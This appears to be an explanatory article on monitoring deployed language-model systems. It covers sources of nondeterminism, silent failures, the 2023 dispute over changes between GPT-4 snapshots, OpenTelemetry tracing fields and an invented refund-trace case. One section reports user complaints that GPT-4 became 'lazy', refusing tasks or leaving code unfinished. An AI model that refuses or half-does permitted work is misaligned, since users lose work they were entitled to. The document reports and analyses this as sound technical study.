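# Monitoring how language models behave in production: logging, sampling and human review

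## How the behaviour of a deployed language-model system can change

A large language model calculates how likely each possible next fragment of a text is. Software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Companies use these models to run support chats, coding assistants, search tools and *agents*, which call other software and act on the results. Monitoring such a product in production, meaning with real users, involves some ordinary server work, but also recording what the system receives and produces, checking a share of those records, and working out why the answers have changed.

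A *behavioural change* is a lasting difference in how a system responds to the same kind of input. Engineers call it a *regression* if it follows a change to the system and makes the answers worse. *Drift* is a gradual change in inputs or outputs, whether or not anyone has modified the system. None of these terms implies that the model is at fault, since it is only one of the system's many components. The company that receives complaints often does not run the model.

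### One request, from the customer to the answer

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary from run to run, works through the example of a support agent that handles a refund dispute. The customer's message goes to the *harness*, the code around the model that builds its prompt, manages its context and runs its tools. The harness combines the message with a system prompt (standing instructions that the customer never sees), the conversation so far, passages that a search has pulled from the refund policy, and descriptions of the available tools to form one long sequence of text. A router may then choose which model gets this text, perhaps a cheap one for simple questions.

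The sequence then goes to the *serving stack*, the hardware and software that run the model and turn its probabilities into text. The stack passes the sequence through the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and produces the output one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If the output is a tool call, such as a lookup of the order, the harness runs it, adds the result to the text and sends everything to the model again, so one customer message can lead to many model calls. A *trace* is the linked record of every step taken to answer one request, and a *span* is a single timed step within it, such as a model call or a tool call.

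At every layer, somebody can alter the answer:

| Layer | A change that would alter the answer | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| User input | Customers start pasting in whole email threads | The user |
| System prompt | An editor adds "keep replies short", and the refund deadline drops out of the answers | The company that builds the product |
| Retrieved documents | Someone uploads a new policy and leaves the old one in the search index | The company |
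| Harness | A new version discards older messages sooner, to save money | The company, or the provider if it supplies the harness |
| Router | Simple-looking questions start going to a weaker model | The company or the provider |
| Serving stack | The provider switches to different chips, or to a *quantised* copy of the weights, which stores each number with fewer digits | The provider, unless the company hosts the model itself |
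| Weights | The model name in the company's code now points to a newer model | The provider, unless the company hosts the model itself |
| Sampled tokens | Someone raises the temperature, a setting that gives unlikely tokens a better chance | The company, where the provider allows it |
| Tool calls | The order database renames a field, and lookups come back empty | The company or the tool's owner |

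Control can also move between parties, and several entries in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) record shifts from the customer to the provider. In September 2026 OpenAI began offering agents with a harness that it runs itself, including the step that condenses a long conversation. On 30 October it changed the default for that step so that condensing happens in the background, which slightly changed the harness for customers who had never touched the setting. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, does not accept a custom temperature.

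Whether the weights change depends largely on the model name a company requests. A *snapshot* is a fixed, dated version of a model that a customer can request by name. A floating name, such as OpenAI's chat-latest, points to whichever model the provider currently prefers. OpenAI changed the model behind chat-latest on 7 October and 24 November 2026, each time recommending other models for production use. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes the company's 2023 argument for snapshots, which is that most measures improve with a new release, but "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse".

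A snapshot fixes a model's weights, but the system that serves it can still change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists possible changes behind the same address, without claiming that every provider makes them. A provider could change the software or hardware, serve a quantised copy, or use a lighter model at busy hours. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in how two of its models encoded images. The model names stayed the same, but results on visual tasks improved, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Snapshots also expire, so pinning one mostly postpones the change to a date the company can plan for. OpenAI gives notice before it withdraws a model, which leaves customers time to test a replacement.

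Careful teams test a change before it reaches everyone. An *offline evaluation* runs the changed system on a prepared set of inputs instead of *live traffic*, the requests that real users send. It can find only the faults that those inputs trigger. A *canary release* gives the change to a small share of users first. During a canary release, two users who ask the same question can reach different versions of the system.

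### Why the dashboards stay green

Conventional monitoring counts errors, delays and crashes. A web server marks each reply with a status code, and code 200 means that the request succeeded only in the sense that the server sent a reply, even if the reply was a bad one.

Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, describe a fault they found while stress-testing a gateway, software that passes requests between an application and several model providers. When two processes served the same conversation, each read its history, added a message, called the model and wrote the history back. The second write erased the first, so messages disappeared from the conversation. Every request returned 200, and delays and error rates looked normal. They noticed the fault only because they were running a benchmark of conversational consistency, and its scores dropped whenever many sessions ran at once. The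 model was working correctly, but on an incomplete conversation. Their catalogue has five entries. They also reserved a category for changes in the model's own behaviour, which are often discussed, but found no case documented to their standard.

The best figures on how often monitoring fails come from Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines the company's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for other cloud services. The monitors also raised more false alarms (11.0% compared with 3.8%). In 14.5% of the severe incidents studied closely, the service returned wrong or unusable output without an error. Faulty graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most models) could produce gibberish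 in this way. Part of the gap is probably due to the services being new, since nearly half were still in development or preview and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other software. The figures are also almost three years old, so the gap may have narrowed.

Bad output accounts for a large share of failures in self-run models, too. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of user-reported failures in open-source models, attributed 33.9% of them to poor generation quality.

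Faults are harder to notice when a language model turns them into readable prose. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documented 22 failures over eight weeks in one personal-assistant system with 4,286 automated tests. In one of them, a logging bug saved an error page in place of news items. The model then wrote an industry analysis about a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system delivered it as a routine digest. A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the 22 failures. This figure is weak evidence about failures in general, because Wu counted only failures that had stayed silent for a while and studied a single system with a single operator. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, looked more broadly and found that 53% of 36 public incidents were silent. Those incidents came from court documents, regulatory filings and published post-mortems,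 which are likely to over-represent failures that nobody caught in time.

One remedy is to score the text itself, but this works only if the score moves with correctness. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured how consistent a model's replies were. The score fell slowly from 0.79 to 0.64, long after most of the accuracy had gone. Between the sixth and fifteenth exchanges, it rose while accuracy halved. An alarm triggered by falling consistency would not have gone off during that period, because the replies were becoming more alike.

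### Why two different answers prove nothing

Most systems choose tokens partly at random, on purpose. The model gives each candidate token a raw score z, and the serving stack converts the scores into probabilities with a formula that includes the temperature T:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T), where the sum runs over all candidates j

Hydari and Iqbal illustrate this with four possible first moves for the refund agent, scored 2.5 (look up the order), 1.35 (escalate to a person), 1.0 (ask a question) and −1.0 (refuse). The probability that two identical requests would get different first moves is one minus the sum of the four moves' squared probabilities.

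| Temperature | Look up | Escalate | Ask | Refuse | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 24% |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 53% |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 68% |

At the middle setting, the agent is more likely than not to start differently for two customers with the same complaint, even though nobody has changed anything. The difference compounds in an agent because a lookup and an escalation lead to different next steps.

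A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the top-scoring token. This happens because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The variation is commonly attributed to the many parallel cores of a GPU, which finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, September 2025) rejects that explanation for the ordinary running of a model, because a server given exactly the same set of requests returns exactly the same results.

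To save money, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The low-level routines on the chip split up their sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. Usually this has no visible effect. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

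He tested this by sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With routines rewritten so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten routines were slower: in a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used serving engine, adopted the same approach within weeks. A company that hosts its own model can therefore get repeatable answers if it accepts slower processing,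 but a customer of somebody else's service usually doesn't have that option.

Outputs can also vary with the hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that outputs changed with the number and type of GPUs, as well as with batch size. The instability was several times larger in BF16, a common number format, than in FP16, which uses the same amount of memory but keeps more significant digits.

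These effects are large enough to change test results. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* ran five hosted models, all configured to be deterministic, ten times each on eight tasks, and accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. If a team reruns its evaluation once and the score drops by a few points, the drop may be noise. To show that behaviour has changed, the team needs to compare many answers from before the suspected change with many from after it. Chauvin and colleagues provide an example of how results can vary without such a change. For two weeks in August 2025, they sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x", and the probabilities it returned fluctuated around a steady average. A lasting shift in that average would have been worth investigating.

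### Three complaints in the same words

"It's got worse" can mean that the system changed, that the inputs changed, or that the user's expectations did.

Inputs can change without anyone deciding to change them. A product may attract a new kind of customer, or satisfied users may start giving it harder work. Conversations also get longer, and in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* accuracy fell within the first 20 exchanges even though the tasks got no harder. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, describes what happens when a conversation outgrows the model's context window and the earliest messages drop out. The user notices an abrupt change of personality or goal, but the system records no error. This is hard to classify as a change in either the input or the system, because the code is the same but behaves differently once a conversation reaches a certain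 length.

Users' expectations can also change, and the records don't show it. Someone who has spent a month with a newer model elsewhere may find the old one dull, and someone who has learned more about a subject may start to notice errors that were there from the beginning. Both may sincerely report that the system has declined when it hasn't, so the sincerity of a report doesn't show whether the system has changed.

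Keeping the input constant helps to distinguish changes in the system from changes in its inputs or in people's expectations. A *fixed probe* is a prompt sent unchanged at regular intervals to see whether the answers change. New customers and rising standards can't affect the result, provided the scoring also stays the same. *Replay* means sending a recorded request again with one part of the system altered, to find what caused a difference. If last month's requests still get answers of the same quality, the inputs become the more likely cause, and the company can compare recent requests with older ones. If neither these tests nor the comparison finds a change, changed expectations are the remaining explanation. The evidence for them is weak, however, because a real regression on a kind of request that nobody probed or replayed would look the same.

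## 2023: The first dispute over whether a deployed model had changed

Before chatbots, companies rented machine-learning models from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others. The customer's software sent a recording, a photograph or a sentence to the provider's API (the interface through which one program calls another) and got back a label, such as "five" or "happy". Researchers studying how to monitor such systems mostly looked for changes in the inputs, assuming that the model stayed fixed. Checking the inputs can't detect a change in the model, because a new model can label the same data differently.

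Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Did the Model Change?*, tested that assumption. They took 12 standard datasets for speech recognition, sentiment and facial emotion, and ran each through three commercial services in spring 2020 and again a year later. In 12 of the 36 combinations of service and dataset, accuracy moved by more than one percentage point. The data were the same both times, so the services must have changed. Most of the differences were between one and three points, but one of Google's exceeded 20. IBM's speech service lost seven points on a set of spoken digits, partly because it now labelled more "fours" as "fives". The study appeared in its final form in 2022, as *How Did the Model Change?*

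A customer who tracked only accuracy would have missed much of this. *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) extended the record to 63 combinations and found shifts in more than 60% of them. On one set of spoken digits, IBM's accuracy rose by four points in a year while about a fifth of its labels changed, presumably because the update fixed some errors and introduced others. Microsoft's average confidence score on the same set rose by about 30% while its accuracy fell slightly. A company that sent low-confidence cases to a person would have sent fewer of them as the service got slightly worse.

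### Two versions of GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and a second version in June. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced on 13 June that applications using "stable model names", such as gpt-4, would move to the new versions on 27 June, though the names would stay the same. Complaints started almost at once. Virtualization Review's *New OpenAI Functions Flop Amid 'More Stupid' Dev Complaints* (2023) quotes a developer who had tested the new version of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's older model, and found it much worse in French. In the title of the post, the developer pleaded with OpenAI to keep the old version.

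In July, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of both models. Both snapshots were still available, so the researchers could ask each the same questions. The results describe only the differences between those snapshots, so they can't confirm or refute complaints about ChatGPT from before the June release.

For one task, the researchers asked each model whether a number was prime, telling it to think step by step and then answer yes or no. On 500 numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, and its average answer shrank from 821 characters to about four. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. For the coding task, the researchers took 50 recent "easy" problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, asked for the code only, and sent each answer unedited to the site's automatic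 judge. They called an answer "directly executable" if the judge accepted it. The share of GPT-4's answers that were directly executable fell from 52% to 10%.

Other results were harder to rank as better or worse. The June GPT-4 directly answered 5% of 100 sensitive questions, compared with 21% in March, and it did slightly better on visual puzzles. Some news outlets nevertheless ran headlines saying that ChatGPT was getting stupider. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were improving or declining.

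### Capability and behaviour

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied the same month in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They distinguished between a model's *capability*, what it can do under some prompt, and its *behaviour*, what it does in response to a particular prompt. A model gets its capabilities mainly from pre-training, which takes months and is too expensive to repeat. Developers then adjust its behaviour by fine-tuning, which is further training that is cheaper and repeated regularly. Fine-tuning can bring out a capability or suppress it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expected capabilities to stay largely constant between versions while behaviour varied widely, and they argued that everything in the study fitted that pattern.

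All 500 numbers in the prime test were prime, so a model that always said "yes" would have scored 100% and one that always said "no" would have scored zero. Narayanan and Kapoor also tested the models on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30 so that a model couldn't succeed by looking at the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called these numbers prime too, and the June version almost always called them composite. These results suggest that the default answer had changed from "prime" to "composite" and that neither version could do the task.

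The coding result had a simpler explanation. The June version put three backticks and the word "python" before its code and three backticks after it. Chat windows use these marks to format code, but LeetCode's judge treats them as errors. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the study had not checked whether the code was correct. The judge did require each program to pass its tests, but the score combined correctness with formatting. A re-analysis quoted in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, removed the marks and resubmitted the June answers. The judge accepted 35 of the 50, compared with 26 of the March answers.

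Chen and colleagues revised their paper in October 2023. They added composite numbers and new tasks, and scored the code both ways.

| Task given to GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying primes, all numbers prime | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| The same, primes and composites mixed | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy" numbers, with step-by-step prompt | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers, without it | 27.0% | 32.0% |
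| Code accepted as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Code accepted after removal of formatting marks | 52% | 70% |
| Opinion-survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions answered by searching Wikipedia, through an agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |

The revised figures bear out the objection about code completely, since the apparent collapse becomes an improvement. They are less kind to the claim that both versions were equally bad at primes. If the new set was evenly mixed and the scores on primes held, the March version must have judged about 70% of the composites correctly, which is far from always answering "prime". The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement, because the revised paper's examples include 4323, which is divisible by 3, and Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded such easy cases. (The March version got 4323 wrong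 anyway.)

The two sides also interpreted the model's written steps differently. Narayanan and Kapoor quoted an answer from the March version about 19997 that listed the possible factors and said that none of them divided it, but showed no division. They concluded that the model was only pretending to check. The revised paper prints another answer from the March version about the same number, which gives a quotient for each of the 33 odd primes up to 139. Because the same version can produce both answers, neither transcript shows how the model usually reached its answer.

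The happy-number task gives better evidence of a practical loss. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. The model had to count the happy numbers in a short interval, so it could not succeed by always answering "yes" or "no". Asking for step-by-step work raised the March version's accuracy by 56.6 points but the June version's by only 3.2. The June version usually answered that there was exactly one happy number. It had largely stopped working through the problem when asked to, although another prompt might still have got it to do so.

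The weak point of the distinction between capability and behaviour is that a capability can only be observed through behaviour. A claim that a model still has a capability therefore depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for a prompt that brings it out. Narayanan and Kapoor showed that the original paper contained no evidence of lost capability, which does not prove that GPT-4 had lost none.

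The distinction matters to someone running a product mostly because the repairs differ. A few lines of code can strip out formatting marks, and a new prompt may restore step-by-step work, but only a different model can replace a lost ability. Either way, the product is broken until it is repaired. The agent in the last row of the table failed in March for much the same reason as the code did in June. It was built with LangChain, a popular software framework, and expected replies in a set format. In one case the March GPT-4 found the right answer but presented it differently, and the agent returned an error. In another test, the researchers asked for a yes or no in square brackets, and compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5% because the June version capitalised the first letter. A program looking for the exact lower-case word would fail on nearly every reply, though a person would hardly notice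 the change.

Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this part of the case. They wrote that a change in behaviour can affect users much as a loss of capability would, and that deployed code might break. The recommendation by Chen and colleagues that companies keep testing the models they depend on therefore survives the criticism, though their headline claim about primes doesn't. One of their controls also survives, in which they ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey. Its answers differed on only 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for June, compared with 27% between the two versions, so random variation couldn't account for most of the gap.

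The study did not support a popular suspicion that OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-4 worse to save money. OpenAI denied doing so, and Zaharia said he and his co-authors were not suggesting it. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) thought users were more likely noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. He still considered the lack of release notes perhaps the biggest story, because developers were building on a platform that changed every few months without the changes being documented.

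### The "lazy" GPT-4

A second wave of complaints came late in 2023, when users reported that GPT-4 refused tasks or left code unfinished. On 8 December, OpenAI's ChatGPT account posted on X that the company had not updated the model since 11 November and that any laziness was unintentional. The account then added that it didn't mean the model had "somehow changed itself", according to Search Engine Roundtable, a site covering the search industry. It explained that an update might make only some prompts worse, and that customers and employees might take a long time to notice. If so, the date when complaints peak doesn't reliably show when the model changed.

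The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* quotes OpenAI as calling training an "artisanal, multi-person effort". The company said separate training runs on the same data could produce models that differed noticeably in style, in what they refused and in test scores. Before a release, it ran offline evaluations and A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users, but neither had prevented the complaints.

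One theory was that the model had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. A developer, Rob Lynch, gave GPT-4 Turbo, the version released that November, the same coding task with either a May or a December date in the system prompt, 477 times each. Willison reproduced his figures, which put the average answer length at 4,298 with the May date and 4,086 with the December one, a gap that chance alone would almost never produce. But shortening an answer by 5% is a much smaller change than leaving a program unfinished. Even if the date explained some of the laziness, the cause would be a change in the input rather than in the model.

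OpenAI treated the complaints as real enough to act on. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), published on 25 January, announced a new GPT-4 Turbo snapshot, which the company said was intended to reduce "laziness". The makers of Aider, a coding assistant, already had a benchmark for lazy coding and ran it on the new model. According to Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version*, the January model scored worse than November's when it had to present its edits in one format, and better in an older format that gave lower scores overall. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) had warned in a talk the previous October that a test may measure its own prompt instead of anything intrinsic to the model, and a ranking that reverses with the edit format is a good example. In early February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that GPT-4 "should now be much less lazy",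 as Nagpaul (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*

### What a dated snapshot guarantees

Dated snapshots made the GPT-4 comparison possible and let developers avoid the June switch. On 20 July 2023, OpenAI promised that each pinned model was stable, "meaning that we won't make changes that impact the outputs".

Customers have to take that promise largely on trust, because they see only the outputs. Chauvin and colleagues used a much cheaper test than repeated benchmarks to monitor 189 model endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months, and detected likely changes at several of them. A snapshot also doesn't help a customer who uses a floating name, and the January 2024 release added another floating name, the trade publication CIO Dive reported. Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024) wrote that providers documented the performance effects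 of their updates poorly.

Snapshots are also available only for a limited time. OpenAI first planned to withdraw the March 2023 snapshots that September, three months after their successors appeared, but postponed this to June 2024 at the earliest after customers objected. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives the March GPT-4's shutdown date as 26 March 2026, with six months' notice and GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 as the suggested replacement. The two GPT-4 Turbo snapshots from the laziness dispute had the same shutdown date.

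Requests for a snapshot fail once it is removed, so customers have to migrate even if the replacement behaves differently. They may soon have to migrate again. According to Private DevOps, a technical site, OpenAI told developers in June 2026 that it would remove the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on 11 December. A customer who moved to that snapshot on the March GPT-4's last day would have had less than nine months to use it.

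The shutdown also prevents anyone from putting new questions to the March GPT-4 through OpenAI's API. But Chen and colleagues had published their test data and the models' answers, so other researchers can still rescore what both versions wrote in 2023.

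## 2023 to 2026: Recording requests so that a change can be traced

A company that suspects that its own product has changed seldom has an archive like the one Chen and colleagues published for GPT-4. The provider may have withdrawn the old model and someone may have since edited the prompt, so the only evidence of how the product used to behave is what the company recorded at the time. Between 2023 and 2026, engineers made such records by adapting distributed tracing, which they already used for web services.

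### From web requests to model calls

A purchase on a large website can pass through a dozen programs, each with its own log. Distributed tracing links their records of the same request. The first program gives the request an ID and passes that ID on with every call it makes. Each program then records a span, which contains the ID, a reference to the caller's span, the start and end times, and a set of named fields. Software joins the spans into a tree, so an engineer can see which step called which and how long each took.

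OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes formats and software for these records, extended them to language models. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, an early version of the rules, represented each request to a model as one span. Later versions added spans for document searches, tools and whole agents. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* uses a coding assistant as its example. The agent has a span at the top of the tree, and each model call and tool call has its own span beneath it. If the agent takes 45 seconds to answer a simple question, an engineer can see whether the delay came from the model, a slow tool or a loop of retries.

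The tree includes only the steps that somebody has set up the software to record. Wang (2026) discusses how this limit applies to gateways in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, published by the gateway vendor TrueFoundry. A gateway can log the model requested, the model that answered, the delay and the tokens. It can't log a document search or tool call that happens inside the application, so the harness has to record those.

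Teams also need to use the same field names. OpenObserve, a monitoring vendor, gives the example of two engineers who record the same call, but one names the field "model" and the other "llm_model_name", so nobody can build one dashboard from both. OpenTelemetry's *semantic conventions* are an agreed list of names and meanings intended to prevent this.

### The standard fields and their status

The conventions for generative AI are in wide enough use to build on, but they are not final. In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository so that they could develop separately, and Wang had found no official release there by 21 August. Holloran (2026) reported in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* on 4 December that everything in the repository was still marked "Development", which means names can change. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, judged in May that the core concepts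 had settled, although OpenTelemetry had given no date for a stable version.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which dates from before the move, requires only the operation type and provider name on every model call. Recording software should include most other fields by default when it has the values, and leave out the more sensitive or bulky ones unless the company opts in.

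| What the span records | Field name | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested | gen_ai.request.model | On |
| Model that answered | gen_ai.response.model | On |
| Tokens in and out | gen_ai.usage.input_tokens, gen_ai.usage.output_tokens | On |
| Why the model stopped | gen_ai.response.finish_reasons | On |
| Temperature | gen_ai.request.temperature | On |
| Name of the tool called | gen_ai.tool.name | On |
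| What the tool received and returned | gen_ai.tool.call.arguments, gen_ai.tool.call.result | Off |
| Documents retrieved | gen_ai.retrieval.documents | Off |
| System prompt | gen_ai.system_instructions | Off |
| Conversation and answer | gen_ai.input.messages, gen_ai.output.messages | Off |

The two model fields matter most when a company uses a floating name. In OpenTelemetry's examples, the requested model is gpt-4 and the model that answered is gpt-4-0613, the June 2023 snapshot from the dispute over GPT-4. A customer who had recorded both in 2023 could have dated the switch to the minute, without relying on an announcement or impressions of the answers. The recorded provider name is less reliable because many other companies offer models through an interface copied from OpenAI's, and recording software can label calls to them "openai".

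The finish reason is usually "stop", which means the model ended its answer normally. "Length" means it hit the limit on output tokens, so the user probably got an unfinished answer. If the share of "length" rises, either answers have become longer or someone has lowered the limit. The trace also has a field for the limit, which can be used to check whether it changed.

Token counts are an easy way to spot changes in the prompt. If the input for one kind of request shrinks by 400 tokens overnight, a passage has probably gone missing. The gateway fault that Pandey and Singh found, which dropped messages from conversations, should have been visible in the token counts, because the input would not have grown as expected with each message.

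Providers define these counts differently, however. They cache parts of prompts that they have recently processed, to avoid repeating the work. Holloran notes that OpenAI's input count includes cached tokens, while Anthropic's leaves them out. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, 9,000 of them read from the cache, OpenAI would report 10,000 and Anthropic 1,000. A company that switched from OpenAI to Anthropic and recorded the counts unchanged would think that its prompts had shrunk by 90%. OpenTelemetry's rule is to record the total, which means adding Anthropic's separate figures together.

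Retries can distort the timings in a similar way. A provider may reject a call because the customer has sent too many, and the harness then retries. A span that covers only the successful attempt makes the call look fast, though the user also waited through the rejected one. The conventions therefore call for one span around the whole operation, including automatic retries.

A change in the conventions can look like a change in the product. If a routine software update renames a field, a chart that depends on the old name goes blank even though the model is behaving as before. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the official list of fields, gives replacements for several old names, such as "input_tokens" for "prompt_tokens". OpenTelemetry told the makers of existing recording software to keep the older names by default and let users opt in to newer ones, so two services in one company can follow different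 versions. The rules also vary by provider, since OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations* extend and override the general ones.

Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) recommends translating all the names in one place, before the data reaches storage. The version of the recording software is also worth including in each trace. Keeping that software up to date is a substantial job. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (November 2026) described a trial in which AI agents wrote recording software for new frameworks and engineers reviewed the results.

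### What else a company needs to record

The standard fields are enough to investigate a slow or expensive request, but often not a change in behaviour. The official list includes the agent's version, the prompt's name and the number of tokens used for reasoning, but not a hash of the prompt, the reasoning effort, the serving region or the hardware. Companies can add their own fields, and Wang advises keeping the standard ones alongside them so that general-purpose tools still work.

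A customer of a model provider can record only its own side of the exchange. The last column of the table below describes such a customer's usual position. A company that runs an open model on its own machines can record everything in the table.

| Record | Change it can reveal | What a provider's customer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Hash and version of the system prompt | An edit to the instructions | Its own prompt, but not instructions that the provider adds |
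| Harness build | A new rule for discarding old messages | Its own harness; for one that the provider runs, little beyond the release notes |
| Feature flags | An experiment that gives some users a different version | Its own experiments, but not the provider's |
| Sampling settings | A higher temperature | The values it sends, but not always the defaults that the provider applies |
| Reasoning effort | Less work before each answer | The level it requests and usually a token count, but often not the reasoning itself |
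| Identifiers and versions of retrieved documents | An outdated policy in the search results | Everything, if it runs the search itself |
| Model that answered | A floating name that points to a new model | The name that the provider reports |
| Serving region | A fault in one data centre | The region, if it chose one or the provider reports it |
| Chips, number format, serving software and batch size | A quantised copy, or a faulty routine | Usually nothing |

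*Feature flags* are switches that turn part of a program on for only some users. *Reasoning effort* is a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers.

The provider reports the name of the answering model. It could replace the weights with a quantised copy under the same name, and only the answers and perhaps the speed would differ in the customer's traces. For the bottom row of the table, the customer has to infer a change from the outputs. If a provider returns an identifier for its server configuration, storing it adds almost no overhead.

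A *hash* is a short code that software computes from a text. The same text always produces the same code, and changing a single character almost certainly produces a different one. A company can therefore store the hash, a few dozen bytes, with each request and keep the full text of each prompt only once. Unlike a version number, the hash also changes when someone edits the prompt without announcing it.

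Harnesses often insert details such as the date into a prompt template, so both the template and the finished prompt need a hash. In Rob Lynch's test of the "lazy" GPT-4, changing the date in the system prompt shortened the answers by about 5%. Only a hash of the finished prompt would have shown that change, but that hash changes every day if the date does, so it is useless as a version label.

Every request's record should include these details because changes overlap. Suppose a shop gives half its users a new prompt in the same week that a floating name moves to a new model. If wrong answers rise from 2% to 6% under both prompts once the new model's name appears in the records, the new prompt is probably not the cause. If they rise only among users with the new prompt, the prompt is probably at least part of the cause. If the shop had switched everyone to the new prompt on the day the model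 changed, the records could not separate the effects of the two changes, and the shop would have to replay old requests.

### A wrong answer about a refund

Here is an invented case. A shop shortened its refund period from 30 days to 14 on 1 November. On 12 November, a customer asks whether she can return headphones that arrived 20 days earlier. The support assistant tells her that she can, because the refund period is 30 days. The shop has added its own fields to the standard ones, and the trace looks like this:

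| Span | Time | Main fields |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent | 3.1 s | Harness build 212; prompt version 18, hash a91f |
| Document search | 0.2 s | Returned "refund-2025", relevance score 0.91 |
| First model call | 1.3 s | Requested "helper"; answered by "helper-0901"; 2,140 tokens in; finish reason: tool call |
| Order lookup | 0.3 s | Delivered 23 October |
| Second model call | 1.2 s | Requested "helper"; answered by "helper-0901"; 2,310 tokens in; finish reason: stop |

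Every step succeeded, and a conventional dashboard would show nothing wrong. The fault is in the document search, which returned last year's policy because someone had left it in the index. The model's answer matched the document it was given, so a better model would probably have made the same mistake.

A change of model could have caused the same wrong answer. The next table compares a correct answer from the week before with both versions of the failure.

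| Field | Correct answer, 5 November | Wrong answer, retrieval fault | Wrong answer, possible model change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document retrieved | refund-2026 | **refund-2025** | refund-2026 |
| Model that answered | helper-0901 | helper-0901 | **helper-1107** |
| Prompt hash | a91f | a91f | a91f |
| Harness build | 212 | 212 | 212 |
| Order lookup | Delivery date found | Delivery date found | Delivery date found |

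Even one trace is strong evidence of a retrieval fault, since the new policy never reached the model. The evidence against the new model is much weaker, because the old model might also have occasionally given a wrong answer despite having the right policy. The shop would need to compare the share of wrong answers from each model on many refund questions for which the search returned the right policy.

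By default, OpenTelemetry does not record retrieved documents, so the most useful row would be missing. The trace with the retrieval fault would then match the correct one in every field except, perhaps, for a slightly different token count. An engineer who found no change in the prompt, the harness or the model's name might conclude that the provider had changed the model without notice.

Vinay describes several mistakes of this kind. When an outside tool fails or changes its data format, teams often blame the model's logic, and when two instructions conflict, they often call the model unreliable. Developers may also search for a fault in the outside system when the model has invented a function name. Vinay gives no figures for how often these mistakes happen. A record of what the tool received and returned would make each one easier to rule out.

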